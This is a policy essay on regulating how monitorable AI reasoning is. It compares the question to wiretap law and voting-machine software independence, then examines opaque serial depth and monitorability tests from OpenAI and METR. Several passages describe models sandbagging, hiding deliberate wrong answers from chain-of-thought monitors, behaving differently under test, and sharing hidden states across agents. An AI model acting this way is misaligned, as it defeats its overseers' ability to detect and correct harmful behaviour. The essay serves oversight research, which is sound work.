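Public funding like CALEA's would work poorly for readable reasoning, because modifying a switch is largely a one-off expense, while the monitorability tax recurs every time a model runs. In the earlier example of two companies, where readable reasoning added $2 to each of a billion tasks a year, CALEA's $500 million would cover three months of the added cost. Exempting existing models would do less harm than CALEA's exemption for old switches, though, because developers replace frontier models much sooner than carriers replace switches.

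### Switches that engineers could tap and models that nobody can read

The largest difference is technical. A phone network has to deliver the caller's words to the person at the other end, so the words pass through it in a recoverable form, and an engineer only has to copy them. The main exception is encryption by the customer, which Congress left out of the mandate. One phone company told the auditors that suppliers generally needed 18 to 24 months to develop the software. The parties argued about what to hand over and who should pay, but they knew interception was possible. A model's continuous thoughts, by contrast, only have to be usable by the model, and no one yet knows how to make every AI architecture monitorable.

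The closest parallel to this problem under CALEA was packet data. Police with a limited order may see a packet's address but not its contents, and in 1999 the FCC could not tell whether companies could separate the two. It kept packet data in the standard, left the technical details open and asked the industry to study the question, and the court let that decision stand. In the meantime, companies could hand over the whole packet, with some loss of privacy. Handing over all of a model's vectors would not replace readable reasoning if nobody could interpret them.

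Two of CALEA's exemptions would therefore have the wrong effect if a legislature copied them into an AI law. The encryption clause excuses a company that supplied the encryption but cannot decrypt it, so its literal equivalent would excuse a developer that trained a model to reason in vectors and had no decoder. The "reasonably achievable" test applies to the equipment in question, regardless of whether the company could have chosen something else. If nobody can read a model's reasoning, monitoring it is not achievable, so developers of the most opaque designs would have the strongest claim to an exemption.

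A drafter could close this gap by excusing a developer only if no readable design could do the same job at an acceptable cost. The outcome requirement would then work much like a design mandate until someone built a reliable decoder.

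## Voting machine rules, written for a property few designs have

Congress could order phone companies to keep their networks tappable because engineers knew how to tap a network. American election officials had a harder problem in the 2000s because they wanted a count that people could check, and one popular kind of voting machine could not provide it, however carefully its maker wrote the software. A rule requiring a checkable count would ban that machine without mentioning it. A law requiring monitorable AI would likewise ban latent reasoning if only models that write out their reasoning could pass, and critics could fairly say that only the law's wording was neutral.

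### A count that nobody can check

After equipment failures in Florida threw the 2000 presidential election into doubt, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002 and paid for new machines. The Act led much of the country to switch to paperless, fully computerised voting, according to NBC News' *U.S. election commission adopts nationwide paper ballot guidelines*. The usual paperless machine is a direct-recording electronic machine (DRE). The voter touches a name on a screen, and the software stores the vote in memory.

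Voters can see a voting machine's screen but not its memory. If a faulty machine displays Smith but stores Jones, the voter doesn't notice the error, and the false record looks like any other. A recount only adds up the same records. Because the ballot is secret, officials cannot ask voters whether the machine stored their votes correctly.

Rivest (2008) argues in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* that the software may well be correct but nobody can establish that it is, because finding every error in a large program is practically impossible on an election budget. Officials can compare the installed program with the certified version, but the certified version may have errors too. They can also run parallel tests, casting known votes on some machines during the election. These tests cover only a fraction of what the machines do, and malicious code may behave correctly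 if it detects the test. Evaluators of AI models have the same difficulty, as Apollo Research found with GPT-6 Astra.

### Paper by statute

The states acted first. Nevada put printers on touch-screen machines across the state in 2004, and California passed a law that year requiring a paper record from 2006. The printer shows the voter's choices on paper behind a window, and the voter compares them with the screen before casting the vote. The paper stays in the machine for a recount.

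North Carolina passed its own requirement in 2005, after a machine in Carteret County lost about 4,400 votes. Officials had expected the machine to store 10,000 votes, but it could store only 3,000. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006), Rivest and Wack doubt that parallel testing would have caught the fault.

These laws named a technology, so they were easy to enforce. But Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and Wack, of the federal standards agency NIST, thought that prescribing a technique had distorted the debate. NIST and its advisers had been considering a rule that each machine produce two records for the voter to check. People then argued about the cost of printers and the usefulness of paper in audits, and overlooked the software that nobody could verify.

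### A definition that does not mention paper

Rivest and Wack called the property they wanted "software independence". A voting system has it if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election outcome. The software may still fail, but any change this makes to the outcome must be detectable.

To apply the definition, Rivest suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all the system's software. If the adversary could change the outcome without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. An examiner can determine this by studying the design, without having to find an actual fault or estimate how likely one is.

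| Design | What exposes a software fault | Software-independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Paperless DRE | Nothing outside the software | No |
| Two linked electronic machines from different makers | Only a comparison of two software records | No |
| Hand-marked paper ballot and optical scanner | A hand count of the paper | Yes |
| Touch screen that prints a ballot for scanning | Voters who check the printout, then a hand count | Yes, if enough voters check |
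| Cryptographic system | Voters' checks and public proofs of the count | Yes |

Paper works because an audit can bypass the scanner. If a scanner misread 5 per cent of the ballots in a large county, a hand check of 100 ballots chosen at random would find at least one error with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A cryptographic system lets people check the count without reading anyone's vote. In one common design, the machine encrypts the voter's choice and commits to the result. The voter can then cast the ballot or challenge the machine to reveal what it encrypted. Because the machine must commit before the voter does either, it risks being caught if it cheats. After the election, officials publish the encrypted ballots with a mathematical proof that the total matches them, and voters use receipts to confirm that their ballots are on the list. Rivest and Wack put the chance of catching an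 altered vote at one half or more in many such schemes. If ten voters whose votes were altered all run the check, the probability that every alteration escapes detection is at most (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

### From a narrow defeat to a federal requirement

In December 2006 Rivest took the idea to the committee that advises on federal voting guidelines. In his slides, *Software Independence and Encouraging Innovation in VVSG 2007* (2006), he proposed the requirement together with a process for considering new designs, including "possibly paperless" ones. The committee narrowly rejected it. According to Benlog's *A Real Shame* (2006), a member representing the engineers' association IEEE objected that all systems should be under "equal scrutiny".

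This was an argument from neutrality, and Ben Adida, the cryptographer who writes Benlog, called it a cop-out. Rivest and Wack's paper gives a fuller answer, which is that if an election result depends on the software being correct, the maker should have to do much more to prove that it is. They thought certifiers could reasonably refuse software-dependent machines or demand a formal proof of correctness. Holding every design to the same requirements would leave voters less protected on paperless machines.

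The committee recommended software independence in 2007, but federal guidelines continued to permit paperless machines for more than a decade. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2021) unanimously adopted the requirement on 10 February 2021 as part of version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG 2.0). The guidelines bind only the states that choose to make them mandatory.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Requirements for VVSG 2.0* (2021) turns the definition into criteria a laboratory can check. The maker must document how its system achieves software independence, and auditors must be able to conduct a meaningful audit even if the system contains malicious software or faulty hardware. Under these requirements, DREs no longer conform, and systems can comply through either voter-verifiable paper or cryptographic verification.

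The explanation in VotingWorks' *Software Independence* is short but satisfactory. Voters mark paper by hand, scanners count it, and an audit of the paper would expose a scanner that miscounted. Adida later co-founded VotingWorks, a non-profit maker of voting machines. He had written his doctoral thesis on cryptographic voting, but the system VotingWorks submitted for certification uses paper.

### How the equipment changed

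Most of the move back to paper happened before the federal requirement, largely through state decisions. Virginia withdrew its approval of paperless touch-screen machines in September 2017, two months before it elected a governor. Christopher Krebs, who ran the federal cybersecurity agency during the 2020 election, said about 82 per cent of ballots had a paper record in 2016 and about 95 per cent in 2020. When the commission adopted VVSG 2.0, NBC News reported that about 8.8 per cent of Americans still lived in places without paper-backed systems.

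VVSG 2.0 did not force any older machine out of use. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* guidance states that existing certifications remain valid. No system met the new version until July 2025, more than four years after its adoption, and a second followed that November, according to a presentation by the Commission (2026). ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that machines from ES&S, a large manufacturer, were still running under version 1.0 in October 2026.

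Money is one obstacle. Democracy Docket's *Despite battles over voting, comity reigns at meeting of federal elections panel* (2026) reports that the commission estimates it would cost $2.71 billion to replace every machine in use with one certified to VVSG 2.0. Congress gave the states $45 million in election grants that year, and at that rate the grants would take about 60 years to cover the cost.

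The cryptographic route has had even less effect. Takoma Park, Maryland, used a cryptographic system for its 2009 city election, but that system also used paper ballots. VVSG 2.0 requires the commission to approve a cryptographic protocol through a public process before a system can use it, but that process did not exist when the guidelines came out. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14248* (2025) found that no such system was on the market and that the commission did not expect to approve any protocols soon. It concluded that the neutral requirement had in practice worked as a requirement for paper.

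The commission may now make that explicit. Its draft of version 2.1, prepared partly in response to a March 2025 executive order by President Trump, would require cryptographic systems to also produce voter-verifiable paper. The commission had not approved the draft by October 2026. If it is approved, a paperless design could no longer qualify, even with strong cryptography.

### Voters who don't look and voters who can't see

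Hand-marked ballots are reliable evidence of what voters wanted because the voters made the marks. A machine-printed ballot is weaker evidence because software made the marks and the voter may not read them. Verified Voting, an advocacy group, told the commission that the machines that print ballots are software-independent only because voters check the printouts, and it wanted the machines to prompt voters to check.

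Rivest's definition assumes that enough voters will notice a false printout. In a study published in 2020, University of Michigan researchers tested that assumption by running a mock election with 241 participants and machines that changed one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40 per cent of participants looked over their printouts and 6.6 per cent reported the error to a poll worker. A spoken reminder to check the ballot, given after it had printed, helped considerably.

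Low vigilance does not make an attack invisible. If 6.6 per cent of affected voters complain and a machine alters 100 ballots, the chance that nobody complains is

(1 − 0.066)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%

But officials would hear from only about seven voters, and would have to decide whether the machine had failed or seven people had pressed the wrong name. A hand count wouldn't resolve this, because the paper carries the altered votes. A system meets Rivest's basic definition if somebody can detect and report the fault, even without tangible proof. He calls a system "strongly software independent" only if officials can also correct the outcome without a new election.

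Disabled voters raise a different objection. Paperless machines could read the ballot aloud through headphones, so a blind person could vote without help. That voter cannot read a paper record and may need software to read it back, which means relying on software again, as paper was meant to avoid. Rivest and Wack recognised this and proposed judging each system by how it works for typical voters, while noting where it differs for disabled ones. They also thought the requirement could help accessibility, because makers could add complex features without proving all the code correct. Both points are reasonable, but a blind voter still gets a weaker guarantee than a sighted one.

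Barcodes create a similar problem for all voters. Some machines print a voter's choices both in words and in a barcode, and the scanner counts the barcode. VVSG 2.0 requires the two to agree, but voters can check only the words. An auditor can find a mismatch by counting the printed choices by hand and comparing the result with the scanner's total.

### Could monitorability be such a property?

Rivest and Wack's definition for elections suggests one for AI: an unnoticed fault in a model must not be able to cause serious harm that nobody can detect. In the AI version of the thought experiment, an examiner would imagine that someone had secretly replaced the model with one trained to deceive its overseers, and ask what evidence would expose it.

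A chain of thought (CoT) is weaker evidence than a paper ballot. A voter can check the paper against the choice she meant to make. The CoT comes from the same model that the overseer is checking, and nobody has independent knowledge of the reasoning to check it against. It is closer to the text that some voting machines print beside a barcode, except that auditors cannot yet read the equivalent of the barcode, which is the model's internal computation. A log of the model's actions is more independent evidence if separate software keeps it and the model cannot alter it, but it would not expose sandbagging.

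OpenAI's tests suggest that readable models would have this property for some tasks but not others. Astra could usually hide deliberate wrong answers from a monitor that saw only its chain of thought, but it could not hide work that needed long written reasoning from a monitor with full access. A regulator could therefore state the property for particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage that takes many steps to plan, but could not yet certify that a model with a readable chain of thought is monitorable in general.

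A correct result is also easier to define for elections than for AI, because one exists once voters have marked their ballots. Rivest's definition excludes subtler influences, such as a screen that shows one candidate's name slightly brighter, because no correct result exists until the voter has chosen. Many of the harms people fear from AI are more like that kind of influence than like a miscount, so an AI rule would have to list the harms it covers and accept that it leaves others out.

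Software independence depends mainly on a system's design, so a system that scans paper ballots stays auditable when its scanner gets a faster processor. But monitorability can decline through training alone, as Astra's growing control over its chain of thought suggests, so the regulator would have to test each new model, not just certify an architecture. Current monitorability tests give scores that depend on the task, the monitor and the prompt, whereas the commission could explain in a sentence why a paperless machine failed the software independence requirement.

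A neutral rule can still justifiably exclude an architecture. States could reasonably refuse paperless machines because a wrong result would have left no evidence, and they could buy optical scanners instead, which most American voters were already using after 2006. An AI regulator could refuse a latent reasoning model on the same grounds if people could detect serious misbehaviour in a comparable model with readable reasoning but not in the latent one. The regulator would need test results for both models, because the readable model should also fail if the same misbehaviour could go undetected in it.

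A legislature that wants to allow new designs also has to provide a way to approve them. The commission wrote requirements for cryptographic voting but had no procedure for approving a protocol, so a manufacturer had little reason to build such a system. An AI law that accepted "any equally effective means of monitoring" would leave developers of latent models in the same position unless it also named a body to judge those means, set a deadline for the body's decisions and funded its work.

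## Opaque serial depth as a measure for any architecture

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. It is the closest equivalent for AI reasoning to software independence in voting machines, which an examiner can check by studying a machine's design. An engineer can calculate opaque serial depth from the architecture before the model is trained, and a drafter could use it as the unit for a limit on unwritten reasoning.

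Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, three researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed the measure in March 2026 in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They wanted to make precise the claim that a transformer has to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks. How hard a task must be depends on how much the model can compute before it has to write something.

### A simplified count

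The idea is easiest to see in whole layers. Take a model with 60 layers and vary only how often it produces something readable.

| Design | Layers between readable steps |
|---|---|
| Writes a token after each pass | 60 |
| Loops all its layers four times before each token | 60 × 4 = 240 |
| Passes 1,000 continuous thoughts before writing | 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 |

The last figure ignores the final pass that writes the answer. If the first model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it also runs through 60,000 layers in sequence, as many as the third. But its overseer can read a new token after every 60 layers, while the third model's overseer has nothing to read until the answer.

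The measure counts sequential steps and ignores how much a model does in parallel. A wider layer can do more at once, but it cannot start a step that depends on a result it doesn't have yet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite work in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. If widely believed conjectures hold, some problems, including a general form of planning, have no shallow solution of reasonable size. A shallow model should therefore have to write down part of a plan for sabotage if the plan is long enough.

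### The definition and the figures

Layers would make a poor legal unit, because engineers don't agree on what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead. They treat a model as a circuit of gates, where each gate does something simple, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. For a network that computes a function f and has S parameters,

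Depth(f) = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f, with size at most polynomial in S

Taking the smallest depth means the result doesn't depend on how a programmer wrote the software. The limit on size rules out a giant lookup table, which could replace any amount of reasoning with a stored answer for every possible input.

The next step is to mark the points in the circuit that people can interpret, including the prompt and the output. If f_u is the computation that produces a marked point u from the marked points before it, then

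opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(f_u) over all marked points u

Nobody can find the smallest circuit for a large network, so engineers calculate an upper bound on depth from the circuit they have. Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n steps, so adding four numbers takes two. A tiny network might have one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies a function, which takes 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3, for a total depth of 9.

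The researchers did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum length of text.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

This is 170 to 190 operations per layer. At that rate, the three 60-layer designs would score roughly 11,000, 44,000 and 11 million.

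Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that takes seconds to calculate a bound on opaque serial depth, though its results for these models are about 28 per cent too high. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But the one they tested had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it on a much shorter text, so the design may explain only part of the gap.

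An upper bound on opaque serial depth suits a regulator fairly well. If the bound is low, the model cannot do much hidden sequential work. A high bound may only mean that nobody has looked for a shallower circuit, but the developer knows the architecture and has an incentive to look for one.

### Which steps count as readable

Someone applying the definition has to decide which points to mark, and that decision can matter more than anything in the architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether an overseer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what a point contains, or looking at how the model was trained. If a step was trained mainly to imitate human writing, its words should carry their usual meanings, although extensive reinforcement learning could weaken that link. The researchers accept that both methods involve judgement.

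DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a whole stretch of text over several steps, each of which passes a draft and a set of vectors to the next. Its opaque serial depth depends heavily on whether those vectors count as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a depth of 608,016 if the vectors are opaque, 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model, and 23,571 if they are readable, 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. They could reduce the vectors to the few tokens the model thought likeliest at each position without hurting its performance, and those tokens were usually guesses at nearby parts of the final text. This supports the lower figure, but only for this model. They warn that different training could make a later model's vectors much more opaque.

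Redwood Research wanted a rule that needs less judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a step as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that step, which can include code and images as well as prose.
- Its vocabulary there has not grown beyond what it learned in that first stage, apart from a few markers with meanings that people assigned.
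- Developers have not changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could translate a model's vectors into long blocks of text after each pass and translate them back before the next. The model would appear to reason in words, but the text would encode the vectors.

Under these conditions, DiffusionGemma's vectors are opaque. Redwood Research also counts blends of several tokens as opaque, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues are willing to treat them as readable. Two careful groups can therefore differ by a factor of about 26 on the same model's opaque serial depth, so a statute would have to specify which definition applies.

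### How neutral the measure is

Opaque serial depth is in one respect more neutral than a ban on looping. A 60-layer model that runs its layers twice gets about the same score as an ordinary 120-layer model, which is appropriate if the concern is hidden computation. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, similarly says of Astra that looping adds computation before the next token, just as extra layers do.

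But the score depends on which steps count as readable, and for reasoning models these are nearly always text. Under Redwood Research's conditions, a chain of thought that training has turned into gibberish still counts as readable, because the model began by learning human language. Continuous thoughts count as opaque even if someone builds an excellent decoder for them. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count the gibberish as readable because they want to settle a model's score before training, when nobody can know how legible its reasoning will be.

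Google DeepMind's broader definition is closer to what Reed calls potentially neutral. It favours text today, but a developer could lower a model's score by showing that people can read its vectors. The drawback is that someone has to judge the evidence, perhaps after the developer has spent a large sum on training.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, the September version of the same work, considers a definition that counts any step as readable if it outputs only a small number of bits, whether or not the output is language. Applying this definition would require almost no judgement, and it would still identify continuous thoughts as opaque. However, this most neutral version of the measure would be less useful to overseers because it would pass a model that reasons in invented tokens, which they might find no easier to follow than vectors.

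### Redwood Research's proposal

Redwood Research's proposal to AI companies, also from September 2026, uses opaque serial depth as the main figure in a wider reporting scheme. Companies would publish the rough spread of depth across their near-frontier models, and outside evaluators would confirm the figures. The spread should include the deepest model in significant use and the models that staff use most, so a company could not hide one very deep internal model in an average.

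Under the second part, companies would publish what they know about how architecture and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and report to the public. Redwood Research suggests a review every six months, and possibly another whenever a new technique produces a near-frontier model with much greater depth. A high depth score would then prompt an outside review but would not stop the company.

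The third part is the published policy on risky architectures, which outsiders could compare with the depth figures. From the figures, they could also see how far a company had moved away from the Frontier Model Forum's preference for designs that need a chain of thought, but not whether it had a good reason.

Most of this would cost developers little. The calculation doesn't require a trained model, and Redwood Research thinks existing AI models can do it well enough from a description of the architecture. The outside experiments would cost more, and companies would have to reveal some intellectual property.

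### Where to set a trigger

A legislature could turn the suggestion into a duty. As an illustration:

> A developer that builds a frontier model with more than twice the opaque serial depth of the reference model must have an independent body review the model's monitorability before putting it to use.

The reference model would be one with a public architecture. A limit set as a multiple of that model's depth is safer than an absolute number because the result depends heavily on the counting method. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood Research's method gives 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found, mainly because it lets each gate do more. If a law set a limit of 3,000 operations without naming a method, Gemma 3 1B would meet the limit under Redwood's method and exceed it under the other.

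The same problem affects a threshold that Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed for deciding whether a model relies mainly on text. He set it at 100,000 serial operations without a readable step. By his count, GPT-3 does about 400 in one pass, so it could loop 250 times before exceeding the threshold. By Google DeepMind's count, Gemma 3 27B would exceed it on the ninth loop.

Agreeing on a method would not settle how large the multiple should be. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the week of the first reports, includes the view of Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who had asked specialists in circuit complexity what a limit on depth can guarantee. They agreed that the limit has to be very low to be worth much, and Irving called a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post takes him to mean hundreds of layers. If he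 is right, a depth limit cannot certify even today's larger models as safe, but it can still show that a new model differs from its predecessors.

The post also gives two rough estimates of the effect of extra depth. In one set of experiments, 1.3 times as many layers was enough to double the length of problem a model could solve without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would increase that length about sixfold. The other estimate is that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a sabotage test. The first estimate would justify a trigger well below a twofold increase in depth, while the second would justify a trigger several times higher. Both estimates are uncertain, and according to the post, a repeated layer would probably add less than a new one.

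Astra is an awkward test case for the illustrative clause because the result could depend on the choice of reference model. After the first reports, Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If the reference model were as deep as GPT-4, Astra would not have triggered the clause, even though its monitorability fell. But Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessor.

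Ryan Greenblatt objected that Pachocki's statement was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. A rule should therefore require developers to report two figures, the greatest depth they use and the greatest depth at which the model still works well. Redwood Research considers the first more important but thinks the second could be informative. For a looped model, the second figure gives better warning because the developer can reach that depth without building anything new.

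Developers may not want to use many loops. According to the post's survey of the research, which an AI model compiled, larger looped models have used fewer loops: 32 in the 3.5-billion-parameter model of Geiping and colleagues, four in a later one, and two in the largest, which has 20 billion parameters. If that pattern holds at the frontier, a trigger would rarely apply to looped models and would mainly guard against continuous thought.

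### A slower-ageing threshold

Like training compute, depth is a proxy for something harder to measure, and a developer can calculate both in advance. But ordinary progress would carry models past a depth threshold much more slowly than past a compute threshold. Redwood Research finds that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. If companies keep increasing training compute fivefold a year, it expects depth to rise by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. By its count, no open model that writes out its reasoning has a depth above 17,000. Switching to continuous thought could multiply a model's depth a thousandfold, so even a generous threshold would for years separate models that use continuous thought from those that write out their reasoning.

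The law firm Cravath (2026) lists latent reasoning among the efficient new designs that make training compute a weaker guide to risk. Opaque serial depth would help there, because it rises with the kind of computation that a compute threshold misses. But a depth threshold could become outdated in other ways. It would burden safe models if it treated only text as readable and researchers learned to read vectors reliably, and it would miss dangerous models if text became uninformative while architectures stayed the same.

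LawAI, a legal research institute, says that any compute threshold "will inevitably become obsolete" and that lawmakers should make definitions easy to update. For depth, the definition of a readable step needs updating at least as much as the numerical limit does. Both belong in regulations or guidance rather than in the statute.

A regulator would also need to grant exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, scores unusually high because it runs a simple balancing calculation on 16 numbers twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run takes 100 steps, which adds 12,200 to the count. The calculation uses nothing that the model has learned, so it could hardly be used to hide a plan, and Redwood Research calls the result a flaw in its definition. A developer could explain such a case to an evaluator without revealing much. Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is a harder case because its extra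 depth comes from a different way of carrying information between tokens. Redwood Research finds this somewhat concerning, but less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

### What depth misses

A high score means that a model has room for long hidden reasoning, but the model may not use it. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) tested several latent reasoning methods and found that, on some tasks, some of them stayed very accurate with the latent steps switched off, apparently because the models had learned shortcuts. If a high score triggered a review, reviewers would examine such a model unnecessarily, which is tolerable, but a ban based on the score would forbid the model for no benefit.

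The opposite error, in which the measure misses a decline in monitorability, is more serious. Training can teach a model to do more in the same number of layers. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a method that gradually removes the written steps from the training examples, as Hao and colleagues did with Coconut, but without replacing them with continuous thoughts. The chain of thought gets shorter while the model's depth stays the same. Redwood Research confirms that its measure would not register this change, nor would it register ordinary reinforcement learning that made the text illegible. The causes of declining monitorability that OpenAI considers most important for Astra would barely change a depth figure.

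Depth also poorly reflects how much hidden information groups of agents share. Models save intermediate results for each token in a cache, and developers could let one agent read another's cache directly. A result from layer 20 of one model might feed into layer 21 of another, so the longest path would still be about as long as one model's stack of layers. A hundred agents could therefore share far more hidden information than one agent holds, with barely any increase in measured depth. Redwood Research proposes that companies separately disclose whether their agents exchange internal states or store them in shared memory. It also suggests a second measure, the total computation a group of models performs without passing through readable text.

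These gaps have led some people to prefer tests of monitorability, which measure the result rather than the design. But tests have gaps too, since a model may reveal more in a test than it would when it had something to hide. A commenter on *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum discussion of limits on latent reasoning, expects a commitment based only on tests to overestimate safety, and asks why companies could not commit to limits on both architecture and test results. The architectural limit would also give researchers more time to learn to read vectors. A statute could use a depth trigger to select models for the most demanding review, but it would still need to require some testing of every frontier model, or the next model like Astra would go untested.

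## Monitorability tests as an outcome requirement

A monitorability test measures how often an overseer notices a particular kind of behaviour, whereas opaque serial depth measures how much reasoning a model can do without showing it. A legislature could write such a test into law without mentioning natural language, much as CALEA required tappable networks without saying how to build them. But the test would have to be good enough to determine whether a company may release its product.

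### OpenAI's three kinds of test

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents the most comprehensive set of tests so far. The set has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and OpenAI divides the evaluations into three kinds.

Intervention evaluations change one thing in the prompt and test whether a monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. For example, researchers add a line to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model then chooses A much more often, the hint has influenced it, and the monitor should find evidence of this in the chain of thought (CoT).

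Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, which human experts list in advance. A model that gets the right answer must have followed one of them, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can check in the output, such as cheating on a programming task. The monitor has to detect this behaviour from the model's reasoning or actions.

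A regulator would mostly need outcome-property tests, because only they show whether a monitor catches harmful actions. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open...*, a critique by researchers who worked with the released tests, argues that the other two kinds of test show at best how well a model explains its answers.

### One score from two rates

OpenAI scores each test by combining two rates. The hit rate is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The clearance rate is the share of runs without the behaviour that it correctly leaves alone. The score, g-mean², is their product:

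g-mean² = hit rate × clearance rate

Suppose a monitor reads 100 runs in which a model cheated and 100 in which it did not. It flags 80 of the cheating runs and clears 95 of the others, so it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flagged every run would score zero, because it would clear none of the runs without cheating. One that decided by coin toss would score about 0.25.

A monitor that caught 95 cheating runs and cleared 80 honest ones would also score 0.76 but would be far more troublesome to use. If a company's model misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 runs, the first monitor catches 80 of them and raises about 5,000 false alarms, while the second catches 95 and raises about 20,000. A law should therefore set the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

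Intervention evaluations need a more complicated hit rate. In the critique's example, a hint raises the share of runs in which a model answers B from 30 to 60 per cent. About 30 of every 60 runs that end in B would have done so without the hint, and nobody can tell which. The monitor therefore gets the maximum hit rate if it flags at least half of the runs that end in B. If the hint had raised the share only from 30 to 31 per cent, flagging one in 31 of those runs would be enough, so the researchers discard questions on which the hint has too little effect.

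Their first method of discarding questions kept many on which chance made the hint appear to work. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) corrected this by using some of the runs to choose the questions and the rest to calculate the score. The correction explained an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run. The test was meant to detect sandbagging, but the model had largely stopped doing it, so there was little sandbagging for the monitor to find. Under the new method, too few questions qualified for OpenAI to report a score.

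If a model rarely misbehaves in tests, the regulator may be unable to measure reliably how often a monitor detects its misbehavior. Rare misbehavior in tests does not show that a monitor would catch the model if it did misbehave, so a law would have to provide for this case.

### What OpenAI and METR found

OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and longer reasoning made them easier to monitor. Reading the chain of thought helped in almost every setting. Scores were very low on one test, which looked for reasoning about pleasing the user. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability. However, two runs are weak evidence about later models, and Astra's scores fell nine months afterwards.

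Besides the trade-off between model size and thinking time, the researchers found two ways to improve CoT monitoring. Monitors improved when they spent more computation on a case, and improved faster if they could read the CoT. It also helped to ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the reasoning behind the replies. A developer could limit the extra computation by using this second method only for suspicious cases.

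METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built an independent test, described in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). A model acting as an agent gets an ordinary software task and a secret side task, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. The monitor sees the ordinary task and a record of the agent's work, but not the secret instruction, and estimates the probability that the agent was doing something else. METR sets the alarm threshold so that 5 per cent of runs without a side task trigger it, then counts how many of the completed side tasks the monitor catches.

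The monitors' average catch rate for GPT-5 was 52 per cent without access to its reasoning and 80 per cent with access. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72 to 78 per cent, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning.

METR first reported a catch rate of 92 per cent for GPT-5 with visible reasoning, then corrected it to 88 per cent in January 2026 and to 80 per cent in July. A law with a pass mark of 85 per cent would have allowed the model in January and excluded it in July, although the model had not changed.

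METR calls the work early-stage and lists its weaknesses. The tests used only six main tasks and nine side tasks. The alarm threshold depends on only about six of the 120 innocent runs, and in the worst cases the margin of error spans about 50 percentage points. A court would probably not let a regulator ban a product based on such an uncertain measurement.

### Five indicators for developers to report

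Davies and Bearman propose that developers report several measurements but not have to reach a pass mark. They choose an indicator for each of five conditions for useful CoT monitoring. The model must produce a CoT and need it, people must be able to read the CoT, it must reflect the model's actual computation, a monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the CoT must help the monitor do so.

| Indicator | What the developer provides | Does it need a CoT? |
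|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Yes for the reasoning, no for the design details |
| Naturalness | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Yes |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects the computation | Yes |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | No |
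| Uplift | The improvement from reading the CoT as well as the actions | Yes |

They selected these from 21 candidates found in research papers, company reports and other sources. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on how informative it was, whether a validated method existed, whether outsiders could verify the result, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers were to adopt it. About ten outside researchers commented on the leading candidates.

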